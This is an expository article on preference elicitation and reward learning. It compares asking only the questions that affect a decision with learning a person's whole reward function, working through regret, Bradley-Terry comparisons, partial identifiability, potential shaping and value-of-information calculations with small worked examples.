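# Choosing preference questions by their effect on decisions

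## What a learner must know about preferences before it acts

Preference elicitation is the study of how a system can find out what a person wants by asking. The system, which may be a household robot, a program that allocates donor hearts or a language model, uses the answers to work out how good different outcomes would be for that person, then acts on the result. Answering takes time and attention, so research largely concerns which questions to ask when only a few are possible. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes the goal as reaching a decision with as few questions as possible, "without fully learning preferences". Some researchers would ask only the questions whose answers could change what the system does, while others would learn the preferences in full because the system may later face decisions that nobody foresaw.

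A learner has to ask about preferences because people can seldom simply write them down. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons for this. People find it extremely hard to turn likes and dislikes into exact numbers. The system needs a number for every state and action, which may mean thousands of numbers. People also confuse how good a situation is in itself with how good it is as a step towards something else. For example, a corridor can seem valuable only because it leads to the kitchen.

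### Reward, policy, return and regret

A reward function assigns each state or outcome a number for how good it is for the person the system serves. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where a robot stands and what it carries. A policy specifies what the system does in each state.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates these terms with a small example. A robot gathers food for a person on a grid that holds a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. It has four moves, and walls block some paths. More food is always better, but the robot does not know at first how much the person likes each item, and it can find out only by asking for ratings. Suppose the true ratings are 3 for the cherry, 5 for the pear, 2 for the apple and 1 for the corn.

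The return of a policy is the total reward that it can expect to collect. A route past the cherry and the apple has a return of 5. In general,

$$G(\pi)=\sum_s f^{\pi}(s)\,r(s)$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward of state $s$ and $f^{\pi}(s)$ is its visitation frequency, meaning how often policy $\pi$ should be expected to reach it. If the floor is slippery and the robot gets to the apple only eight times in ten, the apple's frequency is 0.8 and the return falls to 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Many researchers also discount the future, counting a visit at step $t$ as $\gamma^t$ of a visit for some $\gamma$ below 1. With four moves there is little reason to bother.

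The formula separates visitation frequencies from rewards. The frequencies depend on the environment and the policy, so the system can often calculate or simulate them without asking anyone. It needs to ask questions only about the rewards, which depend on the person.

Regret, $G(\pi^*)-G(\pi)$, is the return lost by following the chosen policy $\pi$ instead of $\pi^*$, the best policy under the true reward. If the robot collects the cherry and the corn, for a return of 4, when it could have collected the cherry and the apple, for a return of 5, its regret is 1. Experimenters can usually calculate regret because they simulate the person and so know the true ratings. A deployed system has to estimate its regret or find an upper limit for it.

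### Asking, updating and asking again

A learner starts with a probability for each reward function that it considers possible. It scores the available queries, puts the best one to the person, and revises the probabilities in the light of the answer. Then it scores the queries again. When the budget runs out, or further answers seem unlikely to help, it computes a good policy for its current estimate of the reward. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

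$$P(r\mid \text{all answers}) \;\propto\; P(\text{new answer}\mid r)\;P(r\mid \text{earlier answers})$$

The left side is the posterior, the learner's probabilities over reward functions after the answers received so far. The factor $P(\text{new answer}\mid r)$ is a model of how people answer, and everything the learner infers depends on it.

For ratings, the usual model is the true number plus some random error. Comparisons, in which a person sees two behaviours and picks one, need something else. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

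$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[R(A)-R(B)]}}$$

$R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the returns of the two behaviours, and $\beta$ measures how closely the person's choices follow them. At $\beta=0$ the person is equally likely to choose either behaviour. At $\beta=1$, the better behaviour has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen if its return is higher by 1, and a 95 per cent chance if it is higher by 3. Suppose someone perceives each return with a random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta=1$ gives the exact chance of picking $A$, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains.

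Because people make mistakes, one answer rarely settles what a person prefers, but a robot's confidence grows quickly when answers agree. Suppose a robot thinks the apple is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than the corn, and the person picks the apple. That answer has probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the robot now puts 73 per cent on the apple being worth more. A second, independent answer for the apple raises this to 88 per cent, and a third to 95 per cent.

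The formula contains only the difference between two returns. Adding ten to both returns leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so comparisons can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point about training language models. The absolute level isn't needed to choose between behaviours, because the best choice also depends only on differences.

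A more serious weakness is that the model treats every mistake as a close call between the options, when people also overlook things. Someone watching a robot carry coffee may judge two paths entirely by their distance from the laptop, and their answer is then no evidence of how close the robot should come to a person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with this by giving each feature of the behaviour its own $\beta$, set to zero for features the person isn't attending to, and by telling people before each question which features to look at.

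The learner also needs a way to score a query before asking it, called an acquisition function. A common choice is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about a specified quantity once the person answers. In Merker and colleagues' robots, that quantity is the full set of reward weights, the numbers that set how much each feature counts. Liu and colleagues similarly describe active learning for language models as a search for the comparisons that most improve the reward model's accuracy. Both are examples of whole-reward learning, in which the learner tries to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function everywhere, and the score does not depend on what the system will do afterward.

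### Why two ratings can do the work of four

On the food grid, a whole-reward learner would ask about all four items about equally often. Lindner and colleagues begin with the routes. Given the walls and the four moves, only two routes could turn out to be best. Both collect the cherry, neither collects the pear, and they part over the apple and the corn. Subtracting one return from the other gives

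$$G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2)=\sum_s\,[f^{\pi_1}(s)-f^{\pi_2}(s)]\;r(s)=r(\text{apple})-r(\text{corn})$$

The cherry has a frequency of 1 on both routes and the pear has 0 on both, so their ratings drop out whatever they are. The robot needs two ratings instead of four. On the numbers supposed above, the pear is the person's favourite food, and learning this would not move the robot by a single square. (If the robot could ask for comparisons, one reliable answer about the apple and the corn would be enough.)

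This is the central argument for decision-relevant learning, which means choosing queries to reduce only the uncertainty that could change the policy or its return. In larger problems the terms seldom cancel exactly, but the same subtraction still shows how much a rating matters. An error of $\delta$ in the reward of a state changes the difference in return between two policies by $\delta$ times the difference in how often they visit that state. There is therefore little reason to ask about a state that all the candidate policies, those that could still be optimal given the posterior, visit about equally often. Lindner and colleagues base their selection rule on this fact, favouring queries about the difference in return between two candidates. The learner needs fewer queries but more computation, since it has to work out which policies are still candidates before it can ask.

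A learner can guarantee an optimal policy while much of its uncertainty about the reward remains. Regan and Boutilier compared strategies for choosing questions on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The learner began with an upper and a lower limit for every reward and asked questions of the form "is this reward at least $b$?". One strategy always asked about the widest remaining interval, and by the end it had cut the total width of the intervals to 15.6 per cent of the original. Another strategy multiplied each width by how often the learner's current policy, or the policy that could most outperform it, would visit the state. This strategy left 67.8 per cent of the original width, but it reduced regret faster and could guarantee an optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average.

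In a more realistic task, dividing computing resources between two servers, the same strategy used questions about only 12 per cent of 900 state-action pairs and brought regret almost to zero in 200 questions. The simulated users in these tests never made a mistake, and the server problem was easier than its size suggests because Regan and Boutilier assumed that extra resources never make a server worse off. So the percentages may not carry over to human subjects. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, agree that questions about regions the policy may never visit are wasteful, but report that picking questions at random has done surprisingly well in some experiments.

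### Three aims that come apart

A learner can try to know the reward function, to know which policy is best, or to have a policy whose regret is small. Exact knowledge of the reward would secure all three, given enough computing power to find the best policy. Short of that, they separate:

- A learner can know the best policy without knowing the reward function, because many different reward functions make the same policy best.
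- A learner can have a policy with small regret without knowing which policy is best, because the leading candidates may have almost equal returns.
- A learner can have a reward function that is accurate on average and still suffer large regret, because its policy may seek out the few states where the error is large.

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) use driving experiments to show that different rewards can produce nearly the same policy. They drew 3,000 random sets of reward weights for an autonomous car, each expressing a different taste in driving, and computed the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths clustered at a few values because many different weights led to similar driving. They add that users judge a robot by its behaviour and don't care about the weights in its planner.

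A learner does not need to resolve near-ties before it acts. If the person rates the apple at 2 and the corn at 1.99, a robot that cannot tell which is better loses at most 0.01 by guessing, and another question would waste the person's time. A learner that had to identify the best policy would keep asking. A result about learning from demonstrations is more general. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, and a policy's expected feature totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of an expert's, then its expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, whatever the weights are. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses this result to explain why a robot can perform about as well as the expert even when the reward it has recovered differs from the true one.

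If a learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, then over $H$ steps it can overrate the chosen policy by at most $\epsilon H$ and underrate the best one by at most $\epsilon H$, so regret cannot exceed $2\epsilon H$. A small average error does not guarantee this bound. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy trained to maximise a learned reward drifts towards whatever that reward overrates, including outputs that were rare or absent when people gave their answers. A reward model can thus pass a test on past comparisons and still produce a bad policy. Conversely, in one simulated task of Lindner and colleagues, their learner found much better policies than its rivals without necessarily having a more accurate reward model overall.

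### When the choices or the model change

The case for asking only two questions depends on the stated set of choices. The cherry and the pear dropped out of the subtraction because of the two routes, which were determined by the walls and the four moves. If a wall were removed or a fifth move allowed, a route to the pear might open, and the robot would have no rating for the person's favourite food. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their method to find a good policy in a single environment, and that it might not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises. When a system uses a reward in situations that differ from those in which it learned it, a problem known as distribution shift, a question it was right to skip earlier can leave a harmful gap in what it knows.

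Some designers accept a longer interview so that what they learn stays useful when the available options change. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) point out that patients, donor supply and clinical practice all change, and the set of feasible allocation policies changes with them. They therefore asked people to compare hypothetical outcomes, whether or not any current policy could produce them, and learned a general reward function from about 40 questions per participant. This modest number depends on their assumption that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of objectives such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant. They prove that without such structure, the information required can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

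The argument also depends on the reward model covering everything the person cares about. Suppose the path to the apple crosses seedlings the person wants to keep, but the robot's reward functions include only food. The robot still treats the person's preferences about the apple and the corn as the only open questions. Even after the person answers both truthfully, the robot walks through the seedlings.

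## Deciding which uses the learned reward must serve

A robot can ignore the pear if it will only gather food on one grid, but not if it will also do the household's shopping. A designer therefore has to write down what the answers are for before choosing any questions. This includes the policies the system could follow, the environments in which it will follow them, and any purpose besides choosing a policy, such as telling a researcher what the person values.

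Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build this list into the definition of the problem. They pair the feedback, which rules out some reward functions, with an application, which consists of the possible outputs and a loss for each output under each reward function. If the application is planning, the output is a policy and the loss is its regret, perhaps in an environment unlike the one where people gave their answers. If the application is to measure how strongly someone prefers one behaviour to another, the output is a number and the loss is the error in it. When nobody yet knows the application, the output can be a reward function and the loss its distance from the true one. They then measure how badly the feedback serves the application by

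$$\min_x\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;L(r,x)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that fit the feedback and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from output $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. This is the smallest loss that the learner can guarantee.

In their illustration, balls, squares and triangles lie along a three-lane road, and a simulated person called Alice likes each to a different degree. After six pieces of feedback, the learner had to estimate how much more reward Alice would get from a policy that always steers right than from one that always steers left. The remaining reward functions allowed any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. If the learner had only needed to pick one of the two policies, the same feedback would have left a smaller worst-case loss, since always steering right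 could lose at most 0.62.

### Differences that never matter

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves their order unchanged. A learner that only has to rank policies therefore does not need to estimate the scale of the reward.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change that leaves the order alone. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

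$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Take the corridor that leads to the kitchen, give it a potential of 4 and every other state 0, and ignore discounting. The robot now earns 4 extra when it enters the corridor and pays 4 when it leaves, so passing through gains it nothing. The extra terms cancel in this way along any route. If the final state has a potential of zero, or the run goes on for ever with discounting, all that remains is the potential of the starting state:

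$$G'=G-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy that starts from $s_0$ loses the same amount, so the order of the policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other added reward can change which policies are optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

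Deducting the reward on leaving is essential. Klassen (2016), in slides of the same title, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step is safe only if all runs have the same length. On the food grid, an extra 1 per step adds 4 to every route. In a task that ends when the robot succeeds, the same bonus can make it worthwhile for the robot to delay finishing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that comparisons can fail to reveal such a constant, because it adds the same amount to two clips of equal length.

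Another change that preserves the ranking of policies is to redistribute reward among an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. Suppose that on a slippery floor the robot reaches the apple eight times in ten and otherwise slides past it. One reward function gives 2 for the apple and 0 for sliding past. Another gives 0.5 for the apple and 6 for sliding past. An attempt is worth 1.6 on average under both, so they rank all policies the same way as long as the chance of sliding past stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution.

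Reward functions that are interchangeable for a given use form an equivalence class. A learner can stop asking questions once it has identified the class that contains the true reward, and Ellis and colleagues (2024) choose questions to identify that class.

### When the scale decides

Suppose someone values one option at 3 and another at 1, and a learner estimates these values as 30 and 10. The error is harmless if the estimates are used only to rank the options, because the order is correct. It matters if the system must choose between the first option and doing nothing, which has a value of 0. If the first option takes effort that subtracts 5 from its value, its true net value is 3 − 5 = −2, and the system should do nothing. Using the learned estimate, the system would calculate 30 − 5 = 25 and go ahead.

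More comparisons between the two original options may never settle this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, values of 3 and 1 with $\beta=1$ imply that the person picks the first option 88 per cent of the time, and so do values of 30 and 10 with $\beta=0.1$. Unless the learner knows $\beta$ from another source, it needs to ask a question that includes the effort. If it asks the person to choose between the first option with its effort and doing nothing, the model predicts that they will choose to act 12 per cent of the time with the small values and 92 per cent with the large values.

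The same difference between two reward functions can thus be harmless for one use and decisive for another:

| Use of the reward | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | Reshuffling between an action's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking policies in one environment | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Weighing a policy against a cost in fixed units | can matter | harmless | harmless |
| Planning after the effects of actions change | harmless | harmless | can matter |
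| Planning with a different discount factor | harmless | can matter | harmless |
| Studying what the person values | can matter | can matter | can matter |

### What different kinds of answer leave open

Some differences survive however many answers a learner collects. Researchers then call the reward partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of various kinds would leave open, and which uses would suffer. They write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ for the result that the user wants, such as an optimal policy. The data are good enough for the use if

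$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. In other words, any two that the data cannot separate must lead to the same result.

Demonstrations by a perfect expert pass this test if the reward will be used to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but not if it will be used to rank the other policies. Watching someone take the best route doesn't show whether the second-best route is nearly as good or disastrous. Demonstrations by an expert who makes mistakes reveal more if the expert picks worse actions less often, in proportions that follow a known formula. These demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and reshuffling, which is enough to rank every policy in that environment.

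Comparisons can also be more informative when the person answering sometimes errs. Suppose a person ranks the cherry above the apple and the apple above nothing, and the learner asks only about single items. The values might be 3, 2 and 0, or they might be 3, 1 and 0. The robot must choose between a sure apple and a path that reaches the cherry half the time and otherwise finds nothing, which is worth 1.5 on average. It should take the apple if the apple is worth 2 and the gamble if the apple is worth 1, but error-free answers are the same in both cases. If the person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=1$, the cherry beats the apple in 73 per cent of answers in the first case and 88 per cent in the second, so the learner could distinguish the cases by asking often enough.

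If people compare clips of every length, including a single move against an empty clip, errors of this kind determine the reward of every move possible in the environment. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. A learner that asks each question once, of people whose mistakes follow another pattern, has no such guarantee. They also show that when two kinds of data leave different ambiguities about the reward, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

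### The case for learning the whole reward

A reward can remain useful after the policy computed from it stops working. Ng and Russell (2000), quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that even a small change in the environment, such as a slipperier floor, can make a learned policy unusable, with no simple way to repair it. The reward still applies, and the system can compute a new policy from it without asking anyone. If the environment gains new states, the designer may only have to extend the reward to cover them.

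Recent experiments give this argument some support. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert across ten small environments with different dynamics, so that the same actions had different effects. They then used these rewards to compute policies for 1,000 new environments. When the training environments all differed strongly from one another, the largest loss in any new environment was about 0.03, compared with 0.05 for a method that learned one robust policy from varied environments and 0.15 for a method that copied the expert's behaviour in one of them.

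One long interview can also replace several short ones. Suppose the walls on the food grid move, and the choice between the best routes now depends on the cherry and the pear. A robot that asked only about the apple and the corn must ask for two more ratings. If it had asked about all four foods, it could plan immediately for any layout with those foods, even if the person were away.

People can inspect a reward more easily than a policy. Someone who reads that the robot values pears at 0 can object before it has gathered anything, whereas a policy for a large task may list actions for thousands of states. Inspection can mislead, though, because potential shaping can make two equivalent rewards look quite different. Conversely, Skalse and Abate note that if every reward is tiny, flipping all the signs barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking of policies. They therefore remove shaping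 and reshuffling, rescale what remains, and then measure the distance between two rewards. They proved that a small distance guarantees small regret in the environment concerned, and that a large one means that optimising the wrong reward could lead to large regret.

Sometimes a researcher wants to know the reward itself. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, had this purpose from early on. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) lists finding the reward that a natural system pursues as one use, alongside teaching machines skilled behaviour. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives the motives of mice in a maze and the preferences of drivers as examples. A good policy would not help a researcher studying the mice, who can already watch how they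 behave.

### Why the whole reward is often out of reach

The answers often cannot reveal the reward, although the argument from reuse assumes they can. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. A learner can easily rule that one out, but other reward functions that fit the demonstrations are harder to exclude. For example, no demonstration on the slippery floor could distinguish the reward function that gives 2 for the apple from the one that gives 0.5 for the apple and 6 for sliding past it. If the floor dries and the robot always reaches the apple, going for the apple earns 2 under the first function and 0.5 under the second. With corn worth 1, the robot should then choose the apple under the first and the corn under the second.

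Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If reshuffling cannot be detected from a kind of data, then wherever the dynamics change, reward functions that fit the data can give an action any average reward. Skalse and Abate extended the result to small changes in the dynamics and found a similar failure when the discount factor changes. All of these results concern worst cases and assume that a reward may depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the slippery-floor problem disappears.

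Villin and colleagues make that simpler assumption, but their learned rewards still transferred well only when the demonstrations came from varied environments. When they learned a reward in a single environment, its largest loss in new environments was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.15 for copying the expert. They proved that if a new environment depends on parts of the reward that no training environment reveals, some error remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects. When all the environments revealed the same information about the reward, copying the expert worked about as well as learning the reward.

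Unlike a learner that only watches people, one that questions them can ask whether they would rather the robot reached the apple or slid past it, and one clear answer distinguishes the two reward functions. But it would have to ask about every move whose reward might matter somewhere, and repeat many of the questions to learn how strong the preferences are. Regan and Boutilier's learner could skip most of the rewards in the server problem because it had only one task to serve.

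The extra answers may also do nothing for the policy: as Bajgar and colleagues note, a learner that already knows which of two actions is better gains only a finer estimate of the reward by asking how much better. Lazzati and Metelli add that designers almost always know the intended use beforehand, which weakens the case for preparing for every use. (All of this takes for granted that the true reward is among those the learner considers.)

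### Choosing between the two aims

Four things decide whether a longer interview is worth it: how many new tasks are likely, what a question costs, whether the person will be available later, and how much harm an error would do. A rough calculation puts them together. Say that learning the whole reward takes $K$ questions, the present decision takes $k$, and each question costs $c$. The designer expects $n$ new tasks that turn on something the short interview left out. For each of these, the system can go back to the person with probability $q$ and ask $m$ more questions. Otherwise it acts without the answers and loses $L$ on average. The long interview pays if

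$$c\,(K-k)\;<\;n\,[\,q\,m\,c+(1-q)\,L\,]$$

On the food grid, $K-k$ is 2. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 1, $n$ is 0.3, and a new layout would need 2 more ratings, with a penalty of 20 for acting without them. If the robot can go back to the person nine times in ten, the right side is 0.3 × (1.8 + 2) = 1.14, which is less than 2, so it should ask only the two questions it needs now. If it can go back only half the time, the right side is 0.3 × (1 + 10) = 3.3, which is more than 2, so it should ask all four.

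The formula is crude. It treats new tasks as separate even though their questions may overlap, so it overstates the burden of asking later when there are many tasks. If the person is always available before the system acts, putting off the remaining questions never increases the total number asked, and some will never be needed. The formula also requires $c$ and $L$ to be on the same scale, and a learner that has only ranked options has no such scale.

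The effort needed to answer a question depends on its form. Choosing between two videos takes only a click. Villin and colleagues observe that a robotics laboratory can easily change the friction or mass of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. When answers take that much effort, the designer has more reason to choose questions that help with tasks they already know about.

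As an intermediate choice, a designer who expects the walls to move but the foods to stay the same can list the likely layouts and ask only about foods that could affect the best route in at least one of them. As the list grows, the learner can ignore fewer differences, until it has to learn almost the whole reward. If an error about one food would be dangerous, for instance because of an allergy, the designer can add a question about that food alone.

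## Calculating what an answer is worth to a decision

Once a designer has settled which decision the answers must serve, a learner can put a number on each question before asking it. This number is the question's value of information, the amount by which the answer would improve the decision on average. For a query $q$ with possible answers $y$,

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid y]\;-\;\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[G(\pi)]$$

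The first term is the expected return if the learner receives the answer, updates its posterior and then picks the best policy. It is averaged over the possible answers because the learner doesn't yet know which one it will get. The second term is the expected return of the policy that looks best now. The difference is never negative, since the learner can always keep its current policy. It is zero exactly when no possible answer would make another policy better than the current one. The difference is in units of reward, so if the penalty for asking is in the same units, the learner can subtract it and ask only if the result is positive.

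*Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) credits Howard with laying the groundwork for this idea in decision theory, and Raiffa and Schlaifer with defining it for choices among options of uncertain worth. Decision analysts have long used it to decide, for example, whether a medical test is worth running. The same formula applies in preference elicitation, where the unknown is the person's reward function rather than a fact about a patient's body.

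### Three bits that are worth nothing

Suppose a system must rent one of two flats for someone. Both are in the same neighbourhood, which is worth $c$ to the person. Flat A also has a balcony worth $a$, and flat B has a second bathroom worth $b$, so A is worth $c+a$ and B is worth $c+b$. In the system's model, $c$ is equally likely to take any of eight values, $a$ is equally likely to be 0 or 10, $b$ is equally likely to be 3 or 5, and the three are independent. The balcony is worth 5 on average and the second bathroom 4, so the system would rent A if it asked nothing.

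If it asks about the balcony, half the time it learns that $a$ is 10 and keeps A. Otherwise it learns that $a$ is 0 and switches to B, which is worth 4. The average is (10 + 4)/2 = 7, an improvement of 2. If it asks about the bathroom and hears 3, it keeps A. If it hears 5, the two flats tie and switching gains nothing. An answer about the neighbourhood changes the value of both flats equally.

Ranking these questions by information gain gives a different order. Information gain is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely values takes three bits.

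| Question | Information gain | Average value of the choice afterwards, leaving $c$ aside | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood ($c$) | 3 bits | 5 | 0 |
| Balcony ($a$) | 1 bit | 7 | 2 |
| Bathroom ($b$) | 1 bit | 5 | 0 |

A whole-reward learner would start with the neighbourhood, learn three times as much as from the balcony question, and choose no better than before.

### From medical interviews to shortlists

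Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used value of information to choose preference questions about prenatal testing. The tests detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but can cause a miscarriage, and the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about each outcome. Their program began with a probability distribution over utility functions (reward functions over outcomes), estimated from other women's answers. It then asked whether the woman would prefer a given outcome for sure or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $s$ and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, choosing the sure outcome shows that its utility is at least $s$.

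The program had to pick both the outcome and $s$, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable $s$ is always one at which two strategies tie, so the program had only a short list of values to check. It stopped asking questions when the expected loss from its current recommendation fell below a threshold. That expected loss equals the value of an answer that would reveal the whole utility function, so no series of further questions could be worth more.

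They tested the program on the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women. Although the model had 108 outcomes, with the looser of two thresholds the program asked an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. With the stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. Losses for individual women were as high as 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the stricter one. A threshold on expected loss limits the average loss across the utility functions that the program estimates to be likely, and that estimate was based on only about 40 other women.

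Many systems show several options and ask which the person likes best. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) notes that finding the most valuable question usually takes too much computation, but gives a shortcut for questions of this kind. The best question offers the same options as the best shortlist, which is the set whose best member has the highest expected value for the person. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proves a matching result for minimax regret, which guards against the worst case instead of averaging.

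Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, turned this into a general method for searching large spaces of options. The name stands for the expected utility of the best option, and the score of a set of $q$ options is

$$\mathrm{qEUBO}(x_1,\dots,x_q)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{f(x_1),\dots,f(x_q)\}\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the value of option $x$ to the person. They proved that if people answer without error, the set with the highest score is also the question with the highest value of information. The argument has two steps. After the person picks a favourite, the system can always recommend it, so the decision after the answer is worth at least the score. Conversely, take any question and note what the system would recommend after each possible answer. A set made up of those recommendations scores at least as high as the decision after the original question is worth. The two maxima must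 therefore coincide.

In the flat example, a person who has to choose between A and B will pick A only if the balcony is worth 10. The expected value of the better flat is 7, leaving $c$ aside, so this comparison is worth as much as the question about the balcony. More generally, if the values of two options follow a normal distribution with the same mean $\mu$, and their difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the score is about $\mu+0.40\,\sigma$. The method favours options that are promising and hard to rank against each other. Uncertainty they share, such as uncertainty about the neighbourhood, does not affect $\sigma$.

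When people make mistakes, the set with the highest score may no longer be the most valuable question. Astudillo and colleagues proved that if answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, extended to larger sets, with $\beta=1/\lambda$, asking about the highest-scoring set gives a decision whose value is within $\lambda C$ of the best that one error-free answer could achieve. For pairs, $C$ is about 0.28. They also proved that if the number of options is finite, each question compares two of them, and some technical conditions hold, expected regret shrinks faster than $1/n$ as the number of questions $n$ grows.

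Expected improvement, a popular alternative, has no such guarantee. It scores a set of options by how far the best of them might exceed the current favourite. When the favourite's value is already known precisely, including it adds nothing to the score, so it is left out of the questions. The questions then compare only the other options with each other, and the answers may never show whether any of those is better than the favourite. Astudillo and colleagues proved that in some problems the regret of expected improvement never falls below a fixed amount.

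They compared the methods on six problems with simulated users, including one built from people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi and another from judgements of which animation looked more like fire. Across 150 questions with two options each, qEUBO did best on every problem except the design of a car cab. qEUBO took 7 to 12 seconds to choose a question, compared with 13 to 25 for a method that maximises information about which option is best. Offering four options at a time reduced regret in fewer questions, but they did not account for the extra effort a real person would need to compare four options.

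### When no single answer changes the decision

All these calculations assume that the learner will ask one more question and then act. This can make useful questions look worthless. Suppose two people are thinking of sharing a flat. Sharing is worth 10 if both are early risers or both are night owls, and −10 if they differ. Declining is worth 0. A system that advises them gives each person an equal chance of being either, independently of the other.

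If the system asks nothing, sharing is worth 0 on average. If it learns only that one person is an early riser, the other is still equally likely to match or not, so sharing is still worth 0. The same holds if it learns only the other person's habits, so each question alone is worth 0. If the system asks both questions, half the time it learns that the two people match and recommends sharing, for a gain of 10. Otherwise it recommends declining, for a gain of 0. The two answers together are therefore worth 5 on average.

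A learner can find this value by looking ahead. Let $V_h(P)$ be the value of having posterior $P$ and being allowed up to $h$ more questions. With no questions left, $V_0(P)$ is the expected return of the best policy. Otherwise the learner can either act now or pay $c_q$ to ask query $q$, which leads to a new posterior $P_y$:

$$V_h(P)=\max\Big\{V_0(P),\;\max_q\Big[-c_q+\sum_y P(y)\,V_{h-1}(P_y)\Big]\Big\}$$

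If we subtract 1 for each question, asking the second has a net value of 5 − 1 = 4 once the system has the first answer. Asking both has a net value of 4 − 1 = 3, so the system should ask the first question even though that answer alone cannot change its advice.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives a larger example with seven outcomes. Six are arranged in a circle, and the person likes two neighbouring ones, but the system does not know which two. Six of its decisions each lead to one of two neighbours with equal probability, and a seventh guarantees the remaining outcome, which is safe and worth about 0.75. If the system asks about one outcome and finds that the person likes it, two pairs remain possible. Choosing the decision for either pair is then worth about 0.725 on average, which is less than the safe outcome. A learner that looks one step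 ahead therefore asks nothing and takes the safe outcome. Boutilier's learner planned a sequence of questions and could find the right pair, for which the matching decision is worth about 0.95.

A different question can also solve the problem. "Do you two keep the same hours?" is worth 5 on its own. In Boutilier's example, the person could compare one of the six risky decisions directly with the safe one. That risky decision has a one-in-six chance of being the right one, which would bring a gain of about 0.2, so the comparison is worth about 0.03 before accounting for the burden of asking. The failure depends on which questions the designer allows as well as on how far ahead the learner looks.

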